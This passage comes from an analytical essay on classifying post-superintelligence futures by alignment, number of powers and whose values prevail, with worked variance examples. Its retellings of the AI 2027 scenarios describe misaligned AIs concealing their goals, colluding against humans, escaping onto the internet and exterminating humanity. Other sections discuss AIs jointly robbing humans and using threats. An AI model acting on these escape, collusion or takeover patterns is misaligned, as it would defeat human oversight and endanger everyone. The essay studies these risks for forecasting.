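| Ecosystem | Collective decisions work (polity) | Collective decisions fail (mob rule) |

The table supports the idea that the number of powers alone doesn't determine the outcome, but its columns don't mean the same thing for every future. Alignment separates good from bad only for the singleton. For the other two futures, the difference is whether the participants can coordinate, which they could do without wanting anything good. Misaligned AIs, for example, could cooperate to divide the world among themselves, but the result would not be an aristocracy in Aristotle's sense.

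Inoue's treatment of the singleton is also inconsistent. In defining the term, Inoue infers that a singleton wouldn't, in principle, consider the welfare of others, even if alignment succeeded. A page later, Inoue says that a singleton whose alignment succeeds takes the welfare of all humanity into account. This second claim treats being aligned as the same thing as serving everyone. But a superintelligence that obeyed one general would be aligned with him, and Aristotle would classify the general's rule as tyranny.

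The ecosystem and multipolar scenarios differ less in how many participants there are than in how much they need one another. A hundred rival AIs could be independent, and five could depend on one another so much that none could survive alone. Inoue builds mutual dependence into the row for many participants, which gives that row an advantage unrelated to their number. Inoue expects the ecosystem to be robust because its collapse would threaten the AIs' own goals. This holds only while the AIs need the other members, and an AI with enough robots may not need people.

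For the same reason, "tyranny" may be too mild a word for a misaligned singleton. Aristotle's master has a selfish reason to keep the slave alive, but a superintelligence that can do all the work itself doesn't.

Inoue doesn't discuss Aristotle's argument that the number is incidental, which would count against using the number to form the rows. Inoue does consider good outcomes more likely in some rows than in others, describing cooperation in a multipolar world as "theoretically possible but highly improbable" and the ecosystem as the most promising of the three. If that is right, knowing the number of powers helps to predict the outcome, even though each number is compatible with both good and bad outcomes.

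### One power, two endings

The machine Bostrom describes and the one in AI 2027 show how far apart two singletons can be. Bostrom's machine enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, with two endings that branch from a single decision.

In the race ending, a committee at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, although the safety team suspects that it is misaligned. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. The two countries' AIs frighten their governments into a huge arms build-up, then propose a peace treaty that would replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 has no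 rival and inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, although the governments believe that it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish.

Life under Consensus-1 is excellent at first. By late 2029 most diseases are curable, poverty has ended and people who no longer have real work live on a luxurious basic income. Most of them conclude that alignment is solved. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are getting in the way of its factories, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Laboratories and data centres soon cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like spaces and approve of everything they see.

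Until mid-2030, someone living under Consensus-1 might not have been able to tell it from Bostrom's machine. Both worlds are safe and rich, and each has one power that nobody can challenge. The two powers have different goals, but the difference becomes visible only when people can no longer do anything about it.

The slowdown ending in AI 2027 is an even closer comparison because it also contains Consensus-1. OpenBrain develops a series of safer AIs, up to Safer-4, a superintelligence that serves its American principals. DeepCent-2 is misaligned here too. It secretly admits this to Safer-4 and offers a deal, and the two AIs divide space between them. Safer-4 gets most of it because its side is stronger. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement even if later orders conflict with it, and they plan new chips that can run only Consensus-1.

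If Consensus-1 can enforce such a treaty on everybody, the world is a singleton by Bostrom's definition in both endings. The enforcer has the same name in each and comes from the same kind of bargain. It exterminates humanity when both of its designers are misaligned, but when one of them works for people, it protects a settlement that gives those people most of the reachable universe.

These are stories whose writers chose what happens, so they aren't evidence about how often a singleton would turn out either way. But they describe in detail how one enforcer could lead to either result.

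### Several powers, with and without an ally

The two multipolar worlds in the four-cell grid, Millidge's trading AIs and the hostile AIs that mostly ignore people, also have very different outcomes, even though the powers in both have to bargain, threaten or trade.

Bargaining divides resources among the parties involved. It gives people a share if some of those parties act for them, or if people can still offer or threaten something the AIs care about. Superintelligent AIs with their own factories and weapons may need little from people and have little to fear from them. People's share would then depend mostly on whether any of the AIs acts for them.

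The AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario that shows how much one such ally might help. Several American companies are close together in the race, and one of their AIs, Elara-3, is aligned with the United States. Agent-4 is misaligned again, and this time it escapes, spreads its code across the internet and persuades more than a dozen governments to run it. Its partner is Deep-2, the misaligned AI that China relies on.

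After a drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war, the three AIs reach a settlement. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs care so little about Earth that they let Elara-3 have it. They also get more of space than their strength would justify, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk everything.

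In the race ending of AI 2027, two misaligned AIs made a similar deal without an aligned AI taking part, and people ended up with nothing. Here, Elara-3's presence saves humanity and secures a quarter of space. A third misaligned AI in its place would probably just have divided the winnings further. Whether a quarter of space counts as a success depends on how quickly the benefits of extra resources diminish.

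The AI Futures Project also expects a close race between companies to produce more varied AIs, which makes it more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one isn't. Worlds with several powers may therefore be mixed more often than wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. The value of a mixed world depends on how much power each side has.

The similar treaties in these scenarios aren't independent evidence that AIs would settle their conflicts this way. The later scenario took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 after other endings ran into problems, and its author doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. The author also let the deal hold partly because that was easier to work out than a world war.

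Less powerful AI can also lead to opposite outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it, then gives each scenario two very different endings. In the Plateau scenario, development is spread widely, and a leading company makes a last attempt at a much larger model. In one ending, the model disappoints investors, while cheap open tools improve daily life slowly enough for people to adapt. In the other, the model succeeds, and a rival publishes a similar one with protections against misuse. A research collective removes the protections, and criminals use the uncensored copies to overwhelm companies and local governments.

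No AI in Plateau is superintelligent, and alignment doesn't explain the difference between the endings. The hackers' AIs do what the hackers want. The harm comes from more capable AI reaching people with bad aims, and the AI's obedience contributes to it.

### Same values, different numbers

The reverse comparison keeps the values fixed and changes the number of powers. If the most powerful AIs serve humanity, coordination is easier when there is only one. Several AIs can correct one another's mistakes but may waste resources on rivalry. People survive and have some influence in both cases, unless rivalry destroys most of what the AIs were supposed to protect.

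If the AIs are all misaligned, having several might help people in the short run. The AIs might be too busy with one another to bother with humans, or each might want human help against the others. In the race ending of AI 2027, though, DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. It could warn people, but it prefers a deal with Agent-5, which has more to offer than humans do, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans.

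In these examples, changing the number of powers makes less difference than changing the values. This is a judgement about a few chosen cases, and other cases could lead to a different conclusion.

### A numerical example

Putting numbers on the four kinds of future makes the judgement easier to test. All the values below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the best feasible future and 0 is as good as an empty universe.

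| | One power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 70 |
| Misaligned | 0 | 10 |

If the four futures are equally likely, their average value is 42.5. We can compare the two questions by how much of the variance each accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here it measures how uncertain we are about the value of the future. The share of variance a question accounts for is only one test of whether it should be the primary axis, since people also have to be able to answer the question.

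Aligned futures average 80 and misaligned ones average 5, so each group is 37.5 points from the overall mean. Futures with one power average 45 and those with several average 40, so each of these groups is only 2.5 points from the mean. Squaring these distances gives the variance due to each factor, which is 1,406.25 for alignment and 6.25 for the number of powers.

The two averages don't quite determine the value of each future. They predict 42.5 + 37.5 + 2.5 = 82.5 for the aligned singleton, which is 7.5 points too low, and the other three predictions are also off by 7.5. The errors arise because alignment adds 90 points in a world with one power but 60 in a world with several. This interaction contributes another 56.25 to the variance.

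Alignment accounts for 95.7% of the total variance of 1,468.75, polarity for 0.4% and the interaction between them for 3.8%. On these assumptions, learning whether the AIs are aligned removes far more uncertainty than learning only how many powers there are.

The number of powers can still matter to someone who knows whether the AIs are aligned, even though polarity's share is small. One power is 20 points better than several if the AIs are aligned and 10 points worse if they aren't, but these differences largely cancel out when we average over alignment.

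Now suppose competition between powers is much more destructive, perhaps because rivals have to give up most of what they value to keep up. Say this lowers the value of the aligned multipolar world from 70 to 15 and that of the misaligned one from 10 to 5, while the scores for the singleton worlds stay the same.

Alignment still explains the largest share of the variance, but that share falls to 47%. Polarity accounts for 23% and the interaction for 30%. With one power, alignment raises the outcome from 0 to 90, but with several it raises it only from 5 to 15. Knowing only whether a future is aligned, or only how many powers it has, leaves much of the outcome uncertain, because a good future now requires both alignment and a single power. An aligned multipolar world is closer to the misaligned worlds than to the aligned singleton, so a scheme that groups the aligned futures together combines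 very different outcomes.

Changing the odds can have an even larger effect. Suppose the four values are the original ones and one power is still as likely as several, but alignment is 99% likely in either case. Polarity then accounts for 63% of the variance and alignment for only 36%. Misalignment would be as disastrous as before, but it is now so unlikely that most of the uncertainty is about whether an aligned world will have one power or several.

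| Assumptions | Alignment | Polarity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, equal odds | 95.7% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Destructive competition, equal odds | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Original values, alignment 99% likely | 36% | 63% | 1% |

With the original values, polarity accounts for more of the variance than alignment only when alignment is more than about 98.3% likely or less than about 0.4% likely. If alignment has a 90% chance, which many researchers would consider optimistic, it should still account for most of the variance.

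The gains from controlling each factor change in the same way. At equal odds, making alignment certain would raise the expected value by 37.5 points, and making a singleton certain would raise it by 2.5. When alignment is already 99% likely, making it certain would add only 0.75 points, while making a singleton certain would add 9.85. Making a singleton certain raises the expected value in these cases only because the invented values favour a singleton.

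The calculation also assumes that alignment and polarity are independent. If a close race between several developers made misalignment more likely, for example, the number of powers would also be evidence about alignment. Some of the variance could then be attributed to either question, and there would be no single correct way to divide it.

### Splitting the aligned singleton

The example has so far given every aligned singleton the same value, regardless of whom the AI serves. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee that oversees OpenBrain's AIs wonders whether it could instruct them to balance everyone's interests equally. It then has to ask whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, or whether the AIs should follow a compromise between the committee's own members. The members have more urgent things to do and mostly avoid the question. A few months later, Safer-4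 tells DeepCent-2 that it will one day help fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies.

Safer-4 describes its own alignment training as a success, but readers can still disagree about whether the ending is good. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, sum up the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

Suppose a future with an aligned singleton is still worth 90 if the singleton serves everyone, but 10 if it serves one ruler. That 80-point gap is larger than the original 75-point gap between the average aligned and misaligned futures. The ruler's world is also no better than the misaligned multipolar world, even though its AI does exactly what the ruler wants.

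If the two principals are equally likely and the other values and odds are the same as at the start, an aligned singleton is worth 50 on average. Which principal it serves accounts for 33% of the variance, alignment for 62%, polarity for 5% and the interaction for less than 1%. An aligned multipolar world, at 70, is now better than the average aligned singleton. Someone who can't tell whom a singleton would serve might therefore prefer several powers, even if their values favour a singleton that serves everyone.

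A cruel ruler could also make the world worse than an empty universe. If that ruler's singleton were worth −50, whom the singleton served would account for 63% of the variance, alignment for 21%, polarity for 12% and the interaction for 5%. Knowing whom the AI served in one of the four cells would therefore be much more informative than knowing whether it was aligned.

Even this probably understates the importance of the principal, because it treats the aligned multipolar world as a single outcome. The AIs in that world might serve billions of people or a dozen billionaires, and a value of 70 can't be right for both. Someone who expects AIs to serve the public and thinks competition is mostly harmless has good reason to ask about alignment first, while someone who considers alignment nearly certain may learn more from asking about the number of powers or the identity of the principal. They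 could agree on the value of every future in the example and still order the questions differently, because they disagree about how likely each future is.

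## How the number of powers affects whose values prevail

The numerical example treated alignment and polarity as independent. If the number of powers helps decide whose values survive, sorting futures by values alone may overlook one of the causes. A population of AIs could start out serving people and gradually lose ground to AIs that serve nobody. A dozen powers could trade until each had most of what it wanted, whereas a single winner might leave the others with nothing.

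### Selection under competition

If many AIs share an economy and some of them spend part of their income on people, those that don't can invest more in factories, computers and copies of themselves. If the copies inherit their priorities, AIs that spend nothing on people will make up a growing share of the population. The generous AIs will own less and less of the world, even if they stay as well aligned as they were at the start.

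Small differences in growth rate are enough for one group to dominate if the competition lasts. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year. The other gives a tenth of that growth to people, so it grows by 2.7%. The generous group has 43% of the combined resources after 100 years, about 5% after 1,000 years, and about 0.3% after 2,000 years.

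In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that this kind of competition could eliminate everything people care about while producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation. Beings that spend time on play, art or friendship would lose out to beings that only work and reproduce. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed, and that a good singleton could carry out such a policy.

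Competition might also change the AIs themselves. An AI that keeps learning from other AIs may revise its goals. Even if the revisions were random, most would probably move those goals further from what people want, because people want something quite specific.

But while the generous group's share of the world shrinks in the example, its wealth keeps growing as long as there is room to expand. It gets into trouble when that room runs out and its larger rival can seize its resources or outbid it for them. If the powers respect one another's property, a slow-growing group can still survive.

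A patient AI could also avoid falling behind. If it wants the universe to contain happy people eventually, it can put off using resources on them, expand as fast as its most ruthless rival, and turn its territory into something good once there is nothing left to claim. This plan would barely slow its expansion through space. A self-replicating spacecraft already has to carry an AI, star maps and designs for factories, and instructions about what to do at the end would add very little. If they slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. A gap that small would decide the race only if the race went on almost forever, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. The plan also needn't mutate as genes do, because computers can check copies against one another.

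The patient strategy requires foresight and self-control over billions of years. The AI must also be able to defend what it claims, since otherwise it would have to keep putting all its resources into weapons. Somebody also has to give it the right long-term goal before the expansion starts, so on this argument the outcome depends heavily on the values of whoever launches the first spacecraft.

Patience does less for people who are alive during the competition. They need food, land and energy now, and an AI that supplies these gives up resources that its rivals keep. This disadvantage shrinks as the AI economy grows, because supporting ten billion people takes roughly the same resources however large the economy is. If the economy grew a million times larger, supporting them would take a millionth of the share it took before. Selection is therefore most dangerous to people early on, when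 AIs compete for the resources of one planet, and the argument from patience is most convincing about distant galaxies.

### Trade between value systems

Powers with different values can often do better by trading than by dividing everything equally. For example, a conservationist power might mostly want to keep Earth and the nearby stars wild, while an expansionist power might mostly want to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. If each power's ideal future is worth 100 points on its own scale, the conservationist might get 90 points from the nearby region and 10 from the distant one, and the expansionist the reverse.

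| Arrangement | Conservationist's score | Expansionist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both regions | 50 | 50 |
| Each gets the region it cares about more | 90 | 90 |
| The conservationist takes everything | 100 | 0 |
| The expansionist takes everything | 0 | 100 |

Trade gives each side 90 points. If each had an even chance of winning a war, fighting would give each an average of 50, even if the war destroyed nothing.

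MacAskill and Moorhouse put a lot of hope in bargains like this. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought, describes two routes to a great future. In the first, most people come to hold the right moral view and act on it. In the second, only some people do, and they trade with everyone else. They think the second is the more likely route to a mostly great future, which MacAskill defines as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future.

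Bargaining matters especially if the powers are often a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs, as the AI Futures Project expects. If five AIs each had an independent 50% chance of being aligned, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was aligned and a 3% chance that all five were. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because developers copy one another's methods. A shared flaw in training could leave all five AIs misaligned.

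Trade creates much less value when the parties want the same resources. Suppose two powers care only about distant galaxies and value each one equally, but one wants to fill them with happy minds and the other with paperclips. Every galaxy one power gains is lost to the other, so if they were equally strong, each would get half and neither could offer the other a better deal. The result would be half as good as a monopoly by the power that wants happy minds. For someone who values galaxies in this way, the good power's share matters more than its skill at bargaining.

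Threats are a more serious problem because they can make bargaining worse than having no contact at all. In the example, the expansionist might discover that the conservationist hates suffering more than it loves wilderness, and threaten to create billions of suffering animals unless the conservationist gave up some of its territory. Suppose carrying out the threat would lower the expansionist's score by one point and the conservationist's by 100. The conservationist could give up the territory, which would show that threats work, or refuse and risk falling from 90 points to −10. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, warns that threats might be quite hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing if anyone carried them out.

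Trade also fails when a majority bans what a minority wants to buy. Forethought compares this to most rich countries criminalising MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might consider the best goods money can buy. A coalition of powers could similarly ban the most valuable things a future civilisation might produce, perhaps without realising how valuable they are.

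Trade between value systems doesn't require several powers at the top. People with different values trade within a single country, and a singleton could let its inhabitants do the same. It could also punish threats more easily than independent powers could. But its inhabitants could trade only if the singleton allowed it, while independent powers can insist on their share. A singleton could therefore preserve many values, but whether it did would depend on who its principal was.

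### Exclusion by a singleton

A singleton can end both competition and bargaining. If one developer's AI gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else from building a rival, the aims of its principal prevail from then on, or its own aims if it is misaligned. Anyone else's money, votes or property would count only if the singleton chose to honour them.

To exclude its rivals this way, the leading AI needs a lead that grows quickly. Suppose the leader's abilities double every two weeks, and its nearest rival follows the same path 13 weeks behind. The leader will be about 90 times as capable as the rival. If abilities double only every six months, the same lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable, and two such rivals acting together might be stronger than the leader. The doubling time may well be long if each improvement means training a new model for months or waiting for chips and power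 stations.

The leader also has to turn its abilities into control before its rivals catch up. A cyberattack on the rivals' computers might be fast enough. Winning elections or buying up the world's chip supply would probably take too long in a close race. The rivals can see the danger, so they have reason to form a coalition, as European states often did against the strongest among them.

Defences against a bad singleton also work against a good one. If companies secure their computers so well that a misaligned AI can't break in, an aligned AI can't break in either, even to shut down a dangerous rival. Measures that prevent one AI from taking over therefore make it more likely that several AIs with different values will survive.

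If there is a takeover, whose values prevail is likely to depend on who was ahead, which may have little to do with whose values were best. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the possibility that people with the right moral view get their way by force, because they see no reason to expect such people to be better at winning. A singleton also gives developers less chance to learn from mistakes. If their first powerful AI is misaligned, they may do better with the second, but only if the first can't take over.

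One power can exclude the others from most of the future without ruling them. For example, it could control who may launch spacecraft and keep its rivals on Earth until its own colonies are well established. If colonies are easy to defend, it could end up with nearly all of the reachable universe while other powers still governed parts of Earth. Judged by the number of powers on Earth, this world would be multipolar, even though one power's values prevailed almost everywhere.

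A singleton doesn't have to fix its values permanently. A democratic world republic, for example, could have a constitution that requires it to hold elections and protect dissent. A group of powers can also lock in a bad arrangement together, such as through a treaty enforced by an AI like Consensus-1. Having several powers therefore doesn't guarantee against lock-in, but it does make it likely that at least a few different values are represented when the terms are set.

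### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its owner asked. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries largely because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you’re needed," he said. Once AIs work and fight more cheaply, supporting citizens becomes an expense, and a government that restricts their freedoms may gain an advantage over one that doesn't. Voters can replace the politicians, but the next party faces the same competition. Firms, governments and individuals each use obedient AIs to keep up with the others, and may end up with a future none of them wanted.

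Duvenaud argues that people could own the AIs and still miss out on most of the wealth they create, just as the English aristocracy owned nearly all the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the wealth that followed. He admits that he has no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent forever, and he expects the early years to be comfortable for most people. He worries more about a later period when land or energy becomes scarce. By then, an acre that houses ten people in luxury might be able to support simulations of millions of minds, and the government might consider the ten people selfish for keeping it. This pressure comes from competition, so a singleton that served people could resist it. Polarity can therefore matter in this way too, even after alignment has succeeded.

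### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that future AIs may want very different things than people do, but he doesn't think this has to be a disaster. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he describes asking his students what kind of future robots they would like. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop soon afterwards, about two dozen experts were happy to accept very capable robots but thought it essential that they have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups were looking for the wrong thing.

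He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want people they liked, a market for their skills, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence. If they were retiring, their skills would matter less, but they would still want low prices and safety. They wouldn't look for a country with stupid or sickly inhabitants, and they probably wouldn't choose by reading a survey of national values.

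Hanson expects that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like retirees, with little to sell and dependent on the robots respecting their property. If the robots use the same law among themselves as with people, people's savings should buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers. The strangers have to be similar enough to use these methods, but they can want different things.

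An AI's compliance with laws is also easier to check than its values. Neighbours can tell whether an AI has taken someone's land more easily than whether its complicated plan for the economy serves everyone's interests, especially if the AI is better at planning than they are. Even a developer who has solved alignment may not be able to prove having done so to people who had no part in building the AI.

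Hanson doesn't explain in that post why powerful robots would keep obeying the law. Katja Grace, who at first doubted his claim, offers a mechanism in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. Without law, the strongest coalition can take what it wants from others, and the resulting conflicts keep harming members of the group. With law, a very large number of agents commit to defending whoever is under attack, so a strong agent that robs a weak one faces a much stronger group.

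Grace gives two reasons why this could last even among agents with no compassion, and neither depends on human psychology. Anyone planning to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before the rest find out, and each person they approach might report them. One successful robbery also makes another more likely, so an agent that helps rob people today may become a victim later. She allows that compassion and conformity may partly explain it today, and that AIs might have less of both. As a test, she considers how societies treat criminals and hated minorities. Their treatment is often terrible, but she thinks it is usually much better than it would be without law, though she hasn't studied the question extensively.

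The mechanism depends on how power is distributed. If ten AIs each have a tenth of the world's power, a plot to rob everyone else needs at least six of them to form a majority, whereas a single AI with 51% needs no partners. Grace accepts that an agent stronger than the rest of the world combined has nothing to fear from the law. She thinks large differences between AIs and people matter less, as long as there are enough strong AIs to make a plot among them difficult.

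Even then, the AIs could agree to rob only humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson concedes that everyone outside a small group can always agree to kill or enslave its members, and notes that workers could do this to retirees today. To make this less likely, he suggests that human minds running on computers live among other people and use the same institutions, instead of being treated as property or sent into space. Grace makes a similar suggestion for AIs. A sharp line between humans and AIs would give plotters an obvious place to stop, so an AI that joined in would have less reason to fear being next. She thinks that line would be harder to draw if there were many kinds of robots and mixtures of robot and human.

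A commenter on Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. He or she thought fair law might survive if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another, but not under a singleton. Another reader pointed out that engineers who can make robots value the law could presumably give them other good values too. That seems right, and it weakens Hanson's case for choosing law over values. But his proposal might still protect people when alignment fails, as long as there are several powers.

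Property law wouldn't help people who own nothing, as in Tegmark's libertarian utopia. It could also leave people rich and safe on Earth while the AIs used the rest of the universe for something worthless. Hanson mainly asks how people can live well among AIs with strange goals, so someone who cares about how distant galaxies are used still has reason to want the AIs to share human values.

### When shared aims make several powers one

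Values can also determine how many powers there are. If advanced cultures accepted fundamentally the same goals, Bostrom would count them as one agency, and copies of an AI may fit this description much better than human cultures do. If two AIs both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, neither loses anything by handing its factories to the other, so they have no reason to compete.

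Two AIs with similar goals can still be rivals if the goals concern different principals. For example, two AIs may both be instructed to make their owner the richest person in the world, but only one can succeed. Whether aligned AIs act as one power therefore depends partly on whom they serve. AIs that all serve humanity as a whole have reason to pool their resources and defend one another, while AIs that each serve a different state may become rivals for the same reason their states are. To make a good guess at how many powers there will be, we need to know whom the AIs serve as well as whether they are aligned.

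AIs that share a goal may still oppose each other. For example, two AIs that both want to protect humanity may disagree about whether a new technology is too dangerous to build, and each may be willing to stop the other. They may also be unable to tell whether they really share a goal, since a misaligned AI would have good reason to claim the same one. They could trust each other more easily if they could inspect and understand each other's code.

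AIs with different aims can also become one power by making a deal, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in the race ending of AI 2027. The number of powers therefore depends partly on bargaining, which depends on what each side values.

Law may protect people less well when the powerful AIs all want the same thing. Grace argues that a strong AI hesitates to rob the weak because it might be the next victim. A thousand copies of an AI that all want the same paperclips have no such fear, because none of them minds losing its property to another copy. If the copies together hold most of the world's power, they already have the majority they need to rob people, and their victims are easy to identify. People could be safer among three AIs of roughly equal strength that want different things than among those thousand copies, even if none of the three cares about people at all.

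## Which question should come first

No fact about the future makes one order of questions correct, so the case for a primary axis depends on how useful that axis is. People should be able to define its answers without first deciding which futures are good, and people with different moral views should put the same future in the same group. Some evidence about the answer should arrive while there is still time to use it, and the answer should change what somebody does. It also matters how much of the difference between good and bad futures a question explains, but the variance shares in the earlier numerical example depended on invented values and odds, so they can't determine the order by themselves.

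### Defining the question without naming the outcome

When Soares and Bensinger published their grades of outcome, a reader asked whether the exercise was circular. To the reader, misaligned AI seemed bad by definition and humans with an aligned superintelligence seemed good by definition, so estimating how well each would turn out was like estimating how often a machine that creates good outcomes would create good outcomes.

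Bensinger largely accepted this for humans with an aligned superintelligence, where he expected any disagreement to be mostly about what words like "ideally" and "good" mean. He was happy to skip that estimate, although he thought it might provide a baseline for the others.

He defended the estimate for misaligned AI because people who agree that all misaligned AI is bad can still disagree about how bad it is. In his own answers, he took "misaligned" to mean that developers had failed to make the AI do exactly what people wanted, and that it had permanently taken control and done something else, whether close to what people wanted or wildly different. On this reading, Soares's 90% estimate for a universe with little or no conscious experience is a prediction that could be wrong.

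But one of Bensinger's examples brings the outcome back into the definition. He imagines an alien that only wants the universe to contain as much computing machinery as possible. The alien builds an AI that values calculating pi and fills the universe with computing machinery to do it. Bensinger would call this AI aligned with the alien by accident. By Christiano's definition it isn't aligned, since it isn't trying to do what the alien wants. If accidentally aligned AIs count as aligned, no future in the misaligned group can be exactly what the principal wanted. In the extreme case, where "aligned" means "turns out well", alignment would explain nearly all the variance in any example, whatever numbers it used.

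A reader of the five worlds had a different complaint, that Aaronson and Barak had sorted outcomes and not the circumstances that lead to them. Two worlds that differ in one person's decision might end up in different categories, as the two endings of AI 2027 do. The reader wanted categories that people could use when making decisions. Impagliazzo's original five worlds are closer to this. Each corresponds to a mathematical conjecture, and the conjectures rule one another out, so we have always lived in one of those worlds without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that their own worlds differ in this respect, because they also depend on discoveries, laws and social choices, and humanity could move from one to another.

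This complaint applies to polarity as much as to alignment. The number of powers after superintelligence will depend on the speed of takeoff, on bargaining and on who attacks whom, so it is an outcome too. Any list of aftermaths has to sort by how things end up, but it can avoid sorting by how good they are. Sorting by polarity avoids this easily, because the definition of a singleton does not imply that life under it is good or bad.

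The values question can avoid it too if the scheme separates who the principal is, what the AI pursues, and how good the result is. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* comes close. It counts technical alignment as solved if people can give any AI an abstract human preference and the AI will keep it in unfamiliar situations, with a known probability above 90%. A separate branch covers whether the AI is aligned only to its creators, leaving the rest of society with little or no control. Further branches cover the quality of life, such as whether people are better off on average than in 2025. The paper adds that how good life is under an AI aligned to its creators depends on what those creators value, so the definition of creator alignment leaves the quality of life open.

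The table applies the same separation to five futures from *60+ Possible Futures*.

| Future | Principal | What the AI pursues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad human actor | One malicious person | That person's aims | Humanity is destroyed |
| Value lock-in AI | Humanity as it was in 2027 | The values people held that year | People regret those values but can't stop the AI |
| Chinese government AI | The Chinese government | The Communist Party's values | Depends on what one thinks of those values |
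| Convergent morality AI | Nobody | Objective goodness, which it discovers as it improves | Good, if objective goodness exists |
| Far far away AI | Nobody fully | Goals it can easily reach in another galaxy | People are mostly left alone |

In this table, an aligned AI destroys humanity, and an AI that serves nobody may produce a very good future. But if "aligned" doesn't mean "good", we learn less about the value of the future from knowing that an AI is aligned, and anyone who sorts futures by alignment first soon has to consider who the AI's principal is.

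### Whether people with different morals would agree

Two people can agree that a single AI runs the world but disagree about whether that is good. Polarity therefore looks like the more neutral question, especially compared with categories that have a moral judgement built in. The physicist John Preskill asked Aaronson and Barak where their scheme put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Placing that world in the scheme therefore requires a judgement about cyborg life as well as a description of it.

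The quality-of-life branches in *Ranking the endgames of AI development* have the same problem. A reader brought up *Friendship is Optimal*, a story in which an AI moves people's minds into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. The reader would probably class this as an AI takeover that benefits people, but thought it could also count as AI tyranny, as everyone dying, or as a world where people would prefer to be dead. Much depends on whether a person survives being turned into software, so two readers could agree about every event in the story and still put it near opposite ends of the ranking.

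Counting powers also produces borderline cases. In one of the *60+ Possible Futures*, every human has a superintelligent personal assistant, and the assistants obey strict laws and keep one another in check. This could count as a world with billions of powers or one with a single legal order. The AI that leaves for a distant galaxy is a borderline case, like Tegmark's gatekeeper, because it returns only to stop humans from building a competitor. *Ranking the endgames* treats AI as centralised if ten or fewer companies control nearly all of it, so an eleventh company, however small, would change how the world is classified.

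These disagreements are easier to resolve than the one about cyborgs. People could adopt a rule, such as counting a group as a separate power only if no other group can overrule it on anything important to it. They would still have to decide what counts as important, and the line might be somewhat arbitrary, but they wouldn't need to agree on how people should live.

The values question does nearly as well when it concerns whom the AI serves. Supporters and opponents of the Chinese government could agree that an AI serves it. Assessors would find it harder to agree that an AI serves humanity's extrapolated volition, because they would have to judge what people would want after reflection, and each is likely to think that reflection leads towards their own views. *Ranking the endgames* has this problem in its definition of a future of positive value, which requires that more than half of the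 people in that future prefer being alive, in the sense of extrapolated volition and without, for example, having been drugged to say so. Excluding drugged people makes sense, but assessors with different morals will disagree about whether to exclude people whom an AI has raised from birth to be content.

### What people can see early

Metaculus won't settle its question on the five worlds until 2050, and scenario planners can't wait that long, so they look for partial evidence. *How to build foresight scenarios* (Nova, 2006) collects advice that includes watching for early warning signs that a scenario has begun to unfold. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire propose writing the scenarios first and then using them to recognise "weak signals" that people might otherwise miss.

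Signals about polarity are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language model capability. In 2026, it measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

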